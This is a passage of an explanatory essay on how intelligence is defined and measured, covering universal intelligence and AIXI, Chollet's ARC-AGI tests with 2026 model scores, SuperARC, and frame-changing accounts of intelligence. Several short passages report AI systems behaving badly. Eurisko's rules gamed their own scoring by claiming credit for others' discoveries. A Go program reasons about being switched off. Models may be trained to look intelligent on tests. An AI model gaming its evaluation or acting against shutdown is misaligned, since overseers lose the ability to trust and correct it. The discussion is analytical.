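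Memory and planning also raise the score. An agent needs some memory of its actions to discover that alternating is rewarded. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward each round, or climb up for no reward and collect a much larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two rounds ahead climbs.

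The formula uses expected reward because even an intelligent choice can turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Anyone who says "yes" wins the note. After twelve rounds, any sensible person would say "yes" again, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says "yes" in the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say "no" and survive, but only by luck.

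### The best possible agent

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence is *AIXI*, which Hutter had defined a few years earlier. AIXI weights every environment that fits its history by 2^(−K), as in Solomonoff induction. It then calculates how much reward each course of action would bring in each environment and takes the action with the highest weighted average reward.

Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, has the same structure. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if every outcome had a numerical value, or utility, and always chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. In AIXI, the reward serves as the utility and the program weights supply the probabilities. Expected-utility theory constrains starting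 beliefs much less than AIXI does. A person who is certain that the moon is hollow can still make consistent choices, while AIXI must base its starting beliefs on program lengths and update them on the evidence. Universal intelligence therefore includes the rationality that Stanovich finds missing from IQ tests.

### Problems with the measure

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because that would require finding the shortest program that produces a given output. We would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter accept this but argue that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They compare their definition with that of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity of any kind, and no one can check this completely. But if we defined randomness as passing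 a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

A more serious problem is that program length depends on the programming language. Suppose a language has a built-in command for chess, so that chess takes 2 bits and the other two environments take 5 and 6. The chess program's score rises to 0.273 and the learner's falls to 0.041, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two, and they expect this number to be small for reasonable languages. But the formula doesn't define "reasonable", and even a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

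In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter later proved that, for any computable agent, some choice of language brings its score as close as we like to the maximum. They also constructed languages in which AIXI starts with a near-certain prediction that it will lose all future reward if it departs from some fixed routine, so it sticks to the routine and never gets evidence that the prediction is wrong. In practice people would choose an ordinary language, and most would agree that a chess specialist is less general than a good learner. That agreement comes from a shared sense of what is simple, so the measure depends more on human judgement than it first appears to.

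The formula also takes the reward as given. Legg and Hutter chose a reward signal because we can't explain a task in words to every machine, just as we can't to a dog, and because a reward can stand for almost any goal. So the standard of success, which is part of the frame, always comes from outside the agent. An agent can score perfectly without considering whether its goal is worth pursuing, and people disagree about whether that matters to intelligence.

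### Chollet's definition

Universal intelligence depends only on how an agent acts, regardless of how it came to act that way. The AI researcher François Chollet objects to this. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Simplified, the formula is:

intelligence = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (priors + experience), averaged over many tasks

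*Priors* are what the system knows about a task before it starts, whether from evolution, a programmer or earlier training. *Experience* is the practice it gets on the task. Generalising is difficult when the test situations differ greatly from those in which the system practised.

Suppose two people who have never played cards reach the same level of skill at a new card game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000. Most of us would call the first a better learner. A programmer could also give a machine an excellent strategy for the game, and it would play well without practice. The machine's priors would account for nearly all of its skill, and Chollet would credit the intelligence to the programmer.

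This is why Chollet denies that skill alone is intelligence. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, almost any system can become good at a task. The Decoder quotes him as saying that the nature of intelligence is "precisely to adapt to things you don't expect". For example, Legg and Hutter observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

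Chollet's quantities are hard to measure. He defines them in bits, using the same theory as Kolmogorov complexity, so they are uncomputable too. It is also unclear how much training on trillions of words has already prepared a language model for any particular task. Because prior knowledge counts against a system, an adult who learns something quickly because of a good education gets less credit than a child who learns it equally quickly without one. Chen's objection that intelligence would then decline with age applies here, although someone who separates intelligence from knowledge may accept that implication.

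### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test to go with the definition. Each task in the original ARC-AGI, from 2019, shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, a task usually has two to six example pairs, and the rule differs from task to task (Cognizant, *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026). One rule might be to let every object fall to the bottom, and another to delete everything except the largest shape.

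These tasks resemble matrix items, but the solver has to draw the whole answer instead of choosing from four. Chollet limited the knowledge they require to basics that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. He meant this to give everyone roughly the same priors, so that differences in score reflect learning.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules, often several at once. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached only 24%. In March 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, changed the format with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal, so the player has to try things out, learn how the game works, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there.

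The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the tester divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25%. No level scores above 100%, even if the AI needs fewer actions than the person. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. The human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a fairly demanding standard.

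AI systems now come close to the maximum score on all three tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. In the 2026 competition, the winning system on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25% without internet access, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from the Austrian project behind the system. The competition results came out on 4 December. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, every leading model scored below 1% on it. Nine months later, the best score was 81.2% or 100%, depending on how the tester ran the model.

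| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, with the provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December scores, for the last three models in the table, come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which also explains the two columns. In the standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes down from one move to the next. The other set-up also keeps the model's reasoning and condenses it when it gets long. People remember their thoughts between moves, so the second column is arguably the fairer comparison with them, though the standard set-up gives every company's model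 the same conditions.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts help from software features that any customer can use and that nobody built for the test, but not from software that contains knowledge about the test. In an early experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 owed its skill to software of the second kind. It scored 97.1% on one game with software that people had written for that game, but zero with the same kind of help on a game it didn't know.

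### What the ARC-AGI scores measure

GPT-6 Astra's results are striking by Chollet's definition of intelligence. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games, but once a model worked out how a game functioned, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

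Astra's notes are also a good example of compression. Astra recorded the games as short rules and invented a shorthand for each game. In a game with extending arms, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1".

However, the number of actions in the game measures only experience, while Chollet's formula also divides by priors. Opus 5 was the first leading model built after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games, though there is no evidence that it trained on the actual ones. The researcher Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on a private set of puzzle games and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with familiar mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Without similar private tests of Astra, we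 can't tell how much of its efficiency comes from practice on games like these.

Practice can greatly improve scores on the older tests. Cognizant's researchers trained a tiny model, with 75 million parameters (adjustable numbers), only on ARC puzzles. In about four hours on one chip, including the time to answer, it solved 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call this model generally intelligent, and the same is true of Sanghi and Dowe's short program, which got average scores on IQ tests.

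ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite goal. The player isn't told the goal and has to discover it, which a matrix item doesn't require. But the designer has already set the goal, and the player never has reason to replace it. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones.

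### Superintelligence as perfect compression

Zenil thinks Chollet's ARC-AGI is too human-centred, because it requires a system to behave as a person would. He and his colleagues built a test called SuperARC on Solomonoff's and Kolmogorov's ideas and described it in *Nature Communications*. Despite its name, SuperARC isn't a version of ARC-AGI. Zenil told Nautilus that a superintelligence, for this purpose, would be flawless at picking out the key features of data and predicting whatever can be predicted.

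Exact complexity is uncomputable, so Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) estimate it in *SuperARC*. They run an enormous number of very small programs and count how often each short string comes out. A string that many programs print is probably simple. They cut longer strings into blocks and combine the blocks' estimates. This lets them produce sequences of increasing complexity without limit, which makes the test hard to memorise.

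In one task, three forecasting models predicted the last digit of sequences of zeros and ones. On sequences with a hidden recursive rule, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while the other two barely reached 50%, the rate expected from guessing. All three did about equally badly on random sequences, as expected. In another task, chatbots had to write a formula or program that would generate a given sequence of numbers. As the sequences became more complex, the answers grew longer, until some programs just printed the sequence. The researchers report that newer versions of the leading models often did worse than older ones, and conclude that further progress will require combining language models with symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules.

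These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. For a sequence with no regularity, the best available answer is a program that prints it, so even a perfect system's answers would get longer as complexity increased. A model fails only if its answer is longer than it needs to be. The researchers also used their own method both to sort the sequences and as the ideal predictor for comparison. The choice of programming language matters most for short strings, where a difference of a few bits can reverse the order of two candidates.

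The models are also old. The journal received the paper in June 2025, and the chatbots listed as doing relatively well include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both from 2024. Zenil takes the declining scores as a sign that companies train their models to look intelligent on human tests. The companies may equally have trained them for work that customers pay for, which seldom involves guessing the rule behind a string of digits. Zenil told Nautilus that the researchers who expected pattern matching and more data to be enough were more right than he had believed.

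Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't expect people to do well on the test, and they acknowledge that it leaves out parts of human cognition. Both points count against the test on Carnap's criterion of similarity to ordinary use. If a physicist fails the test and a compression program passes it, many people will conclude that it measures something other than intelligence.

### The human level

All of these definitions treat intelligence as a matter of degree, with the human level as just one point on the scale. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would score, but suspect the human score may not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for handling signals from the human senses. Chollet's ratio has no special value at the human level, although ARC Prize uses human efficiency as its threshold for AGI. By Zenil's definition, people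 fall short of superintelligence.

The maximum universal intelligence score is AIXI's, which no real machine can reach. In some environments, people already perform as well as possible. An adult who plays noughts and crosses perfectly can't be beaten by a more intelligent opponent, and greater intelligence doesn't help anyone predict a fair coin. A higher score means better performance only in environments where there is some regularity left to find and use.

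Hutter described a computable version of AIXI that considers every program up to a chosen length and gives each a fixed amount of time. It would do very well with enough computing power, but each extra bit of program length doubles the work. There are more possible 300-bit programs, each about the length of 38 typed characters, than atoms in the observable universe. Computing power alone therefore won't get a machine very far, but better methods can make a large difference. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when testers let it keep its reasoning between moves.

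Anyone who accepts one of these definitions but thinks machines can't surpass people has to argue that the necessary resources or methods are unattainable. Saying that machines only find patterns isn't enough, because under these definitions a machine that found and used patterns well enough would be more intelligent than any human.

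## Intelligence as the ability to change the frame

The definitions so far measure how well an agent handles problems that somebody has already framed. Other writers reserve the word "intelligence" for the ability to change the frame. Cao and Yang (2026) give the most exact recent version of this definition in *Beyond Fixed Representations*. They point out that a typical AI benchmark supplies the whole frame. A programming test, for example, specifies the programming language and the checks that the program has to pass. A high score is therefore weak evidence about whether the system would notice if the language or the checks were wrong for the job.

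Writers often use "changing the frame" to mean different abilities. These include restructuring a problem with concepts the agent already has, judging which considerations are relevant, creating a new concept, and revising the goal or standard of success.

### Four abilities

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sets a puzzle about strings of the letters M, I and U. The player starts with MI and tries to reach MU. At each step, the player may add a U to a string that ends in I, double everything after the M, replace three Is in a row with a U, or delete two Us in a row. Most people begin by producing strings, such as MII, MIIII and MUI, but they never reach MU. MU has no Is, so the player would have to reduce the number of Is to 0. That number starts at 1, and only two of the rules change it, one by doubling it and the other by subtracting 3. Neither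 can turn a number that isn't a multiple of 3 into one that is, so the number of Is never reaches 0.

A computer that only applied the rules could run forever without finding out that MU can't be made. The solver needs only counting and multiples of 3, so this is restructuring, but the solver has to stop trying to make MU and ask whether it can be made at all. Hofstadter considers this typical of intelligence, which can "jump out of the task which it is performing" and look over what it has done. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the whole sentence, in which he adds that intelligence is always looking for patterns. He evidently doesn't see the two abilities as opposed. The solver uses both, first stepping out of the task and then finding a pattern in the counts.

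Judging relevance is hard when nobody has listed the considerations. In the 1840s, the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, and far more women died of childbed fever in one than in the other. In 1846, about 11% of mothers died in the worse clinic and under 3% in the better one. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis considered possible causes such as overcrowding, the position in which women gave birth, and a priest who walked through the ward ringing a bell. Everyone knew that the doctors dissected corpses, but nobody had thought it mattered. Then a colleague died of a similar illness after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis realised that the doctors and students in the worse clinic came to the ward from dissecting corpses, while the midwives in the other did not. He made the doctors and students wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths fell sharply.

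Müller and Cannon mostly mean this ability when they write about frames. They take the word from the "frame problem" in AI, which in its broadest sense is the problem of specifying what is relevant in a situation. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. The general may even decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

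Entropy is an example of concept creation. In the 1850s, the German physicist Rudolf Clausius was studying how engines turn heat into work. He divided each amount of heat by the temperature at which it entered or left the engine, and found that in an ideal engine these ratios add up to zero over a full cycle. The ratios therefore measured changes in some property of the engine's contents that, like pressure, returned to its starting value at the end of each cycle. Clausius named this property entropy in 1865 and could then state the general law that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

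People sometimes revise the standard of success itself. In the seventeenth century, many natural philosophers accepted an explanation of motion only if it came down to particles pushing on one another. Newton's gravity failed this standard because it acted across empty space. The historian Thomas Kuhn writes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists could neither do without Newton's theory nor make it fit the standard. By the middle of the eighteenth century, nearly all of them had given up the standard and accepted attraction as a basic property of matter.

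Müller and Cannon give an everyday example of revising a goal. An adult playing chess with a young child may let the child win, because the point is for both of them to enjoy the game. The adult sets aside one goal for a higher one, as the general does in giving up a battle. It is less clear that anyone can revise their highest goal by reasoning. Müller and Cannon think people can, and that someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think it over and stop. They also consider the rival view that comparing two goals always requires a further goal, which would leave people no basis for reasoning about their highest one.

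Müller and Cannon also imagine a superhuman Go program. If it realises that it can't win once someone switches it off, it has widened its view of what is relevant, but its only goal is still to win. It might also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They doubt that an agent could be capable of one thought and not the other, and this is a step in their argument about existential risk. Even if they are right, the two realisations are different achievements, and evidence of one isn't yet evidence of the other.

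### Exploring a space and transforming it

The philosopher Margaret Boden draws a similar contrast between two kinds of creativity. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes a style of thinking, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules, as a space with rules. In *exploratory* creativity, a person finds new things that the rules already allow. In *transformational* creativity, the person changes or drops a rule, and ideas become possible that the old rules excluded. For example, chemists once thought of organic molecules as strings of carbon atoms. In 1865 August Kekulé proposed that the carbon atoms in benzene form a closed ring, which opened up a branch of chemistry.

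Kekulé didn't need a new concept for this, since everyone knew what a ring was. He didn't need a new standard either. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) points out that chemists could judge the ring by whether it explained the chemical data, as they had judged the strings. So one of the best-known examples of transformational creativity is in some ways closer to solving the nine-dot problem than to inventing entropy, although Kekulé broke a rule shared by a whole science.

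Boden admits that there is no sharp line between exploring a space and transforming it, so someone has to judge which changes are small. *Precis of The creative mind* (Boden, 1994) illustrates this with Western music. At first, a piece stayed in its home key throughout. Composers then allowed themselves a few changes of key in the middle, and later a great many. By the late nineteenth century, a listener might be able to identify the home key only from the beginning and the end. Arnold Schoenberg then dropped the home key entirely. Each step made new music possible, but Boden counts only the last as a major transformation. The others were "tweaks", more like opening a door to an unused room than building a new house.

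Transforming a conceptual space isn't always a greater achievement than exploring it. Wiggins notes that changing the rules of a space could yield a single uninteresting item, while exploring within the existing rules could yield an important discovery. Boden herself says that Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time exploring. These points count against any definition of intelligence that excludes exploration entirely.

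Kuhn made a similar distinction in the history of science. In what he called normal science, researchers solve puzzles within a shared paradigm, a set of concepts, model solutions and standards. They assume each puzzle has a solution, so when someone fails to find it, colleagues tend to doubt the researcher rather than the paradigm. Some researchers begin to question the paradigm only when enough results don't fit it, and the field may eventually adopt another.

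Kuhn's revolutions are rare and usually change several parts of the frame at once. Hofstadter thought instead that small paradigm shifts happen all the time, at every level of complexity, according to a passage that the former AI researcher David Chapman quotes on his website, Meaningness. If Hofstadter is right, solving a good puzzle is a small version of what Newton's successors did, and a puzzle could be a reasonable test of the ability behind both. But we may learn very little about scientific revolutions from puzzles if Kuhn is right.

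### Descriptions and explanations

Chapman himself is interested in how people choose the terms in which to describe a problem. He uses puzzles that the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised in the 1960s. A Bongard problem has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver must work out what distinguishes the two groups. In one that Chapman discusses, every picture contains a triangle and a circle. The triangle is larger in the left group, and the circle is larger in the right group. Chapman found this hard to see because he kept looking at where the figures were and whether one was inside the other. By contrast, someone solving a sudoku knows the rules from the start and only has to apply them.

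Matrix items in IQ tests also have a hidden rule, so they differ from Bongard problems only in degree. A matrix item draws on a short list of features, whereas almost anything could matter in a Bongard problem. Someone solving a Bongard problem has to try out a vocabulary (sizes, positions, numbers of sides) without knowing whether it contains the distinction that matters.

In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives* (Meaningness), Chapman uses "rationality" for systematic, formal methods and *meta-rationality* for informal reasoning about which methods to use and how to apply them. Part of meta-rationality is choosing an ontology, a set of categories for describing the situation. For example, an accountant has to decide whether a company's reputation counts as an asset before using any formula to value the company. Chapman argues that no formal method is right everywhere, so anyone who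 uses one has made such a choice, often by default. Chapman (2024), in *Meta-rational practices*, adds that nobody could write a technical manual for meta-rationality. If so, meta-rationality will do badly on Carnap's criterion of exactness, though researchers could still test whether people who are supposed to be good at it get better results.

The physicist David Deutsch focuses on explanation. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would ruin it. In one Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad while her daughter is in the underworld. A different goddess or a different grievance would explain winter equally well. But if we explain the seasons by the tilt of the Earth's axis, we can't change much without getting them wrong, and the explanation also implies that Australia has summer in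 December.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, uses Deutsch's ideas to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge. Such knowledge comes from guessing and criticism, refers to mechanisms that nobody observes directly, and supports conclusions about what would happen under different conditions. Natural selection has produced knowledge of how to build an eye, but none of it is explanatory, so Thomas doesn't count evolution as intelligent. A system that had absorbed every explanation in a library could solve many problems, but Thomas would call this competence rather than intelligence.

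Creating an explanation doesn't always require a new frame, because Thomas also counts improvements to existing explanations. A new frame can make explanations worse. A conspiracy theorist who treats all contrary evidence as part of the plot has changed the standard of success, and can now adjust the story to fit anything. A definition of intelligence that counted any change of frame would include this case, but Deutsch's requirement rules it out.

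| Author | Term | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | Jumping out of the task | How the solver sees the problem |
| Müller and Cannon | Moving between frames | What is relevant, and sometimes the goal |
| Boden | Transformational creativity | The rules of a style, with or without a new concept |
| Kuhn | Change of paradigm | Concepts, relevance and standards, often together |
| Deutsch | Creating explanations | The account of what is going on, sometimes within the old frame |
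| Chapman | Meta-rationality | The method and the categories |
| Cao and Yang | Closing the vocabulary and verifier gaps | Concepts, and the standard for judging them |

### The vocabulary gap

Cao and Yang use the term *vocabulary gap* for the difficulty of inventing and keeping new concepts. Nearly any new word shortens the description of something, so they set two conditions for a concept to count as extending what a solver can do. Its benefits across a family of tasks must outweigh the burden of adding it, and it must let the solver complete some tasks it previously could not.

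The first condition is:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), summed over every task f in the family

Here π is the new concept and L(π) is the length of its definition in the old language. L(f) is the length of the shortest solution the solver can find for a task within its search budget using the old language, and L′(f) is the corresponding length when π is added to the language.

Suppose people have only positive numbers and want a rule for combining two changes in a bank balance. The rule has to cover two deposits, two withdrawals, a withdrawal larger than the deposit, and one that isn't. Say this takes 40 symbols. They need a similar rule for rises and falls in temperature, and another for steps forwards and backwards. With negative numbers, each rule is just to add the two changes, which takes 10 symbols, but defining negative numbers and explaining how to add them takes 70.

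| Tasks in the family | Total length without negative numbers | Total length with them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 100 |
| 10 | 400 | 170 |

The concept of a negative number is worth defining only when at least three tasks would use it. People who wrote out the cases once and referred back to them from every other task would in effect be using the concept already, because they would have a reusable rule for amounts that can go either way. Negative numbers simplified mathematics in this way. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi gave separate recipes for three kinds of quadratic equation because every term had to be positive. With negative numbers, one formula covers all three.

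Negative numbers also meet the second condition. No positive number gives 5 when added to 8, so someone who has only positive numbers cannot solve the problem. Once they have negative numbers, the answer is −3. The condition also covers tasks whose solution in the old language is too long for the solver to find with its limited resources.

Cao and Yang's two conditions overlap more than they should, because Cao and Yang assign an infinite length to any task the solver can't manage within its budget. If there was at least one such task before, the right-hand side of the formula is infinite, and a concept that makes every task solvable passes the first condition no matter how long its definition is. The simplest fix is to compare lengths only over tasks the solver could already manage, as in the table.

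Machines can already create concepts on a small scale. Cao and Yang mention DreamCoder, a program that solves programming tasks, finds fragments that recur in its solutions and stores them as functions for later use. People supply its tasks and checks. Cao and Yang doubt that any current system could do this more generally. They imagine showing pictures of five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model with no training in mathematics, and assert, without reporting an experiment, that no current system would form the concept of number.

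### The verifier gap

A solver also has to decide which new concepts to keep. Boden (1998) predicted in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* that evaluating new ideas would be harder for AI than generating them. Cao and Yang call the difficulty of evaluating new concepts the *verifier gap*. Sometimes the test of success is clear but slow or expensive to run, as when a new drug needs years of trials. The problem is deeper when a concept's value depends on questions that nobody can ask yet. In 1865, physicists could judge entropy by how much it improved the theory of heat, but not by its use in information theory, which dates from 1948.

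This deeper difficulty may be less common than Cao and Yang suggest. Entropy and the benzene ring were useful by standards that scientists already had, and would have been worth keeping even if nobody had found another use for them. Slow recognition of an idea also doesn't prove that people lacked a standard for judging it. Boden mentions that people reviled Semmelweis for telling doctors to wash their hands, but any doctor would already have counted fewer deaths as a success.

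Negative numbers fit Cao and Yang's account better. Chinese mathematicians were calculating with them about 2,000 years ago, but the English mathematician Francis Maseres was still arguing against them in 1758. To someone who thinks a number has to be an amount of something, a number less than nothing is a mistake, even if the calculations work. People had to change their idea of what a number is before they could fully accept negative numbers.

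Until real results arrive, a system could rely on a substitute, such as how much a concept shortens the description of existing data or how well it predicts unseen data. But the system may learn to score well on the substitute without finding anything of value. In the early 1980s, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb and the rules for judging which ones were worth having. Some rules got high scores by taking credit for discoveries they hadn't contributed to. Cao and Yang warn that any system able to revise its own standards might similarly drift from its original goals.

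Cao and Yang rank AI systems by how much of this work they do without people. At the lowest level, a chatbot gives an answer and stops. One level up, a system proposes answers, tests them against a fixed checker and improves them. DreamCoder is on the next level because it builds its own concepts for tasks that people supply. A system at the top level would choose its own problems, create concepts that work across many fields and revise the standards for judging them. In July 2026, Cao and Yang placed no clear example there. Few individual people would qualify either. Cao and Yang acknowledge that human science partly gets around the verifier gap because many researchers follow their own curiosity, and the wider community later finds out which concepts were worth keeping.

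### Three hard cases

Cao and Yang say that combining old concepts is not enough for open-ended intelligence. But people define most new concepts in terms of old ones, as Clausius did when he defined entropy using heat and temperature. The test is whether people can reuse the combination. Boden gives the example of a sentence about deckchairs on top of a mountain, three miles from some artificial flowers. Probably nobody had thought of it before, but any English speaker could have, and it doesn't help with anything else. William Harvey's comparison of the heart to a pump also combined two familiar ideas, but it let him estimate how much blood the heart moves in an hour and conclude that the blood must circulate. By Cao and Yang's conditions, the pump is a much better candidate for a new concept than the deckchairs.

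Boden calls an idea *psychologically* creative if it is new to the person who has it, and *historically* creative if nobody has had it before. A pupil who works out negative numbers without having come across them is creative in the first sense only. A definition of intelligence should count this achievement, because the pupil's ability doesn't depend on whether someone else had the idea first. Historical novelty is still useful as evidence of that ability, because it rules out copying.

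It is easy to invent useless concepts, such as "snib" for any object last touched on a Tuesday. Boden excludes them by requiring creative ideas to be valuable, and *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) offers a numerical rule for rejecting them. Suppose a person observes (3, 4) and (1, 2) but has a concept only for the first number in each pair. The unexplained parts are 4 and 2, and their squares add up to 20. Under the rule, the person should add a concept for the second number if the penalty for adding it is below 20. The rule rejects a concept for a third property that is zero in both observations, because it would explain nothing and still carry a penalty.

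One weakness of the rule is that it treats imagined observations like real ones. In one of Amornbunchornvej's examples, the unexplained total is 4, too little to justify a new concept. Imagining the same observation twice more raises the total to 12, which is enough, although the person has learned nothing new. The rule would also discard concepts that only become useful later, which is why Cao and Yang want systems to keep some apparently useless concepts for a while.

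### Is changing the frame just a larger search?

If we describe the space broadly enough, any change of frame looks like an ordinary search. In that description, Kekulé was searching among all the shapes a molecule might have, and the solver of the nine-dot problem among all sets of four connected lines. Solomonoff's predictor starts with every program, so it never needs a new frame.

Wiggins makes this objection precise. He describes a creative system with separate rules for what belongs in the conceptual space, how the system moves around in it and how it evaluates what it finds. To change the rules of the space, the system searches among possible sets of rules, using a separate method and standard for that search. Transformation is then exploration one level up. Boden replies that exploration leaves all the original rules in place, while transformation alters some of them. This is true,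 but it depends on which rules we write down, because the rules for changing rules can stay fixed throughout.

The same problem affects claims about machines. Thomas argues that a language model has a fixed space of hypotheses, because training only adjusts numbers within a design that people have chosen. But almost any model with that design could in principle produce any text within its length limit, including the definition of a concept that nobody has thought of, so a fixed space in this sense doesn't rule out concept creation.

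On Meaningness, Chapman considers the related objection that whatever people do when they solve Bongard problems must be an algorithm, and so just another system of rules. He replies that by a system he means, roughly, rules a person can consciously follow and that fit in a book weighing less than ten kilograms. The weight is arbitrary, but the reply depends on the sound idea that the limits of a real solver matter more than what an unlimited set of rules could cover.

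Cao and Yang include such a limit, the search budget, in their definition. Suppose a solver writes answers using ten symbols, and the shortest solution to a problem is 20 symbols long. A computer that checks a billion strings a second would need about 3,000 years to try all 10²⁰ strings of that length. Now suppose the solver also has a concept, with its own symbol, that means the same as a 13-symbol phrase in the solution. The solution shrinks to 8 symbols. With 11 symbols to choose from, there are about 214 million strings of that length, which the same computer can check in about a fifth of a second. The solver could express the solution without the concept, but could not find it in a reasonable time.

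But finding the concept by blind search would take more work than it saves. If the solver tried every possible 13-symbol phrase as a concept and searched for an 8-symbol solution with each one, it would need about 2 × 10²¹ checks, 20 times as many as without any concept. The concept saves work only if the solver has a reason to try that phrase, perhaps because it kept appearing in the solutions to easier problems. This is another reason to judge concepts across a family of tasks. Useless concepts also slow the solver down, since a single extra symbol makes a blind search through 20-symbol strings take nearly seven times as long.

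Wiggins allows for the same distinction, since an idea can belong to a space and still be out of reach for a particular creator's method. An expert organist can harmonise a tune in the style of Bach at first sight, while a beginner struggles even though the rules of the style are the same for both.

According to this reply, whether someone has to change the frame depends on the solver as well as the problem. A computer fast enough to check all 10²⁰ strings wouldn't need the concept. But speed doesn't help when the frame excludes the answer, as in Hofstadter's puzzle, where a faster machine would only produce more strings that aren't MU.

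To test for concept creation, researchers would therefore need to record in advance which concepts a system starts with, how it searches and how large its budget is. They could then remove the new concept and see whether the system does worse. An impression that something new has appeared isn't enough, as Lenat found with AM, the program he built before Eurisko. In the 1970s, AM seemed to invent one mathematical concept after another by making small changes to short programs in the language Lisp. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that much of this success came from the choice of Lisp, where a random change to a short program often produces meaningful mathematics.

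## Whether the two abilities come apart in people

Nearly everyone restructures a problem now and then, though few people ever create a concept as useful as entropy. Restructuring may be a separate ability from the one IQ tests measure, or the same ability applied to harder problems. If it is the same, people who score high on reasoning tests should also do best on problems that require restructuring, such as the nine-dot problem.

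### Getting stuck and getting unstuck

According to the psychologist Stellan Ohlsson, people first see a problem in terms of past experience, and this limits the solutions they consider. If none of those works, they reach an *impasse*, in which they don't know what to do next and stop trying things. *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) describes two ways out, neither of which has to be deliberate. One is to relax a constraint. Someone facing a locked door normally looks for a key, because people aren't supposed to damage doors, but in an emergency an axe may be better. The other is to break up a familiar group, for example by seeing the Roman numeral X as two crossed sticks.

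Knoblich and colleagues tested this account with false equations made of matchsticks, which solvers had to make true by moving a single stick. Twenty students in Hamburg had five minutes per problem, then tried a second set of problems of the same types.

| Problem | Solution | What the solver has to do | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Change the numbers | 40 s | 33 s |
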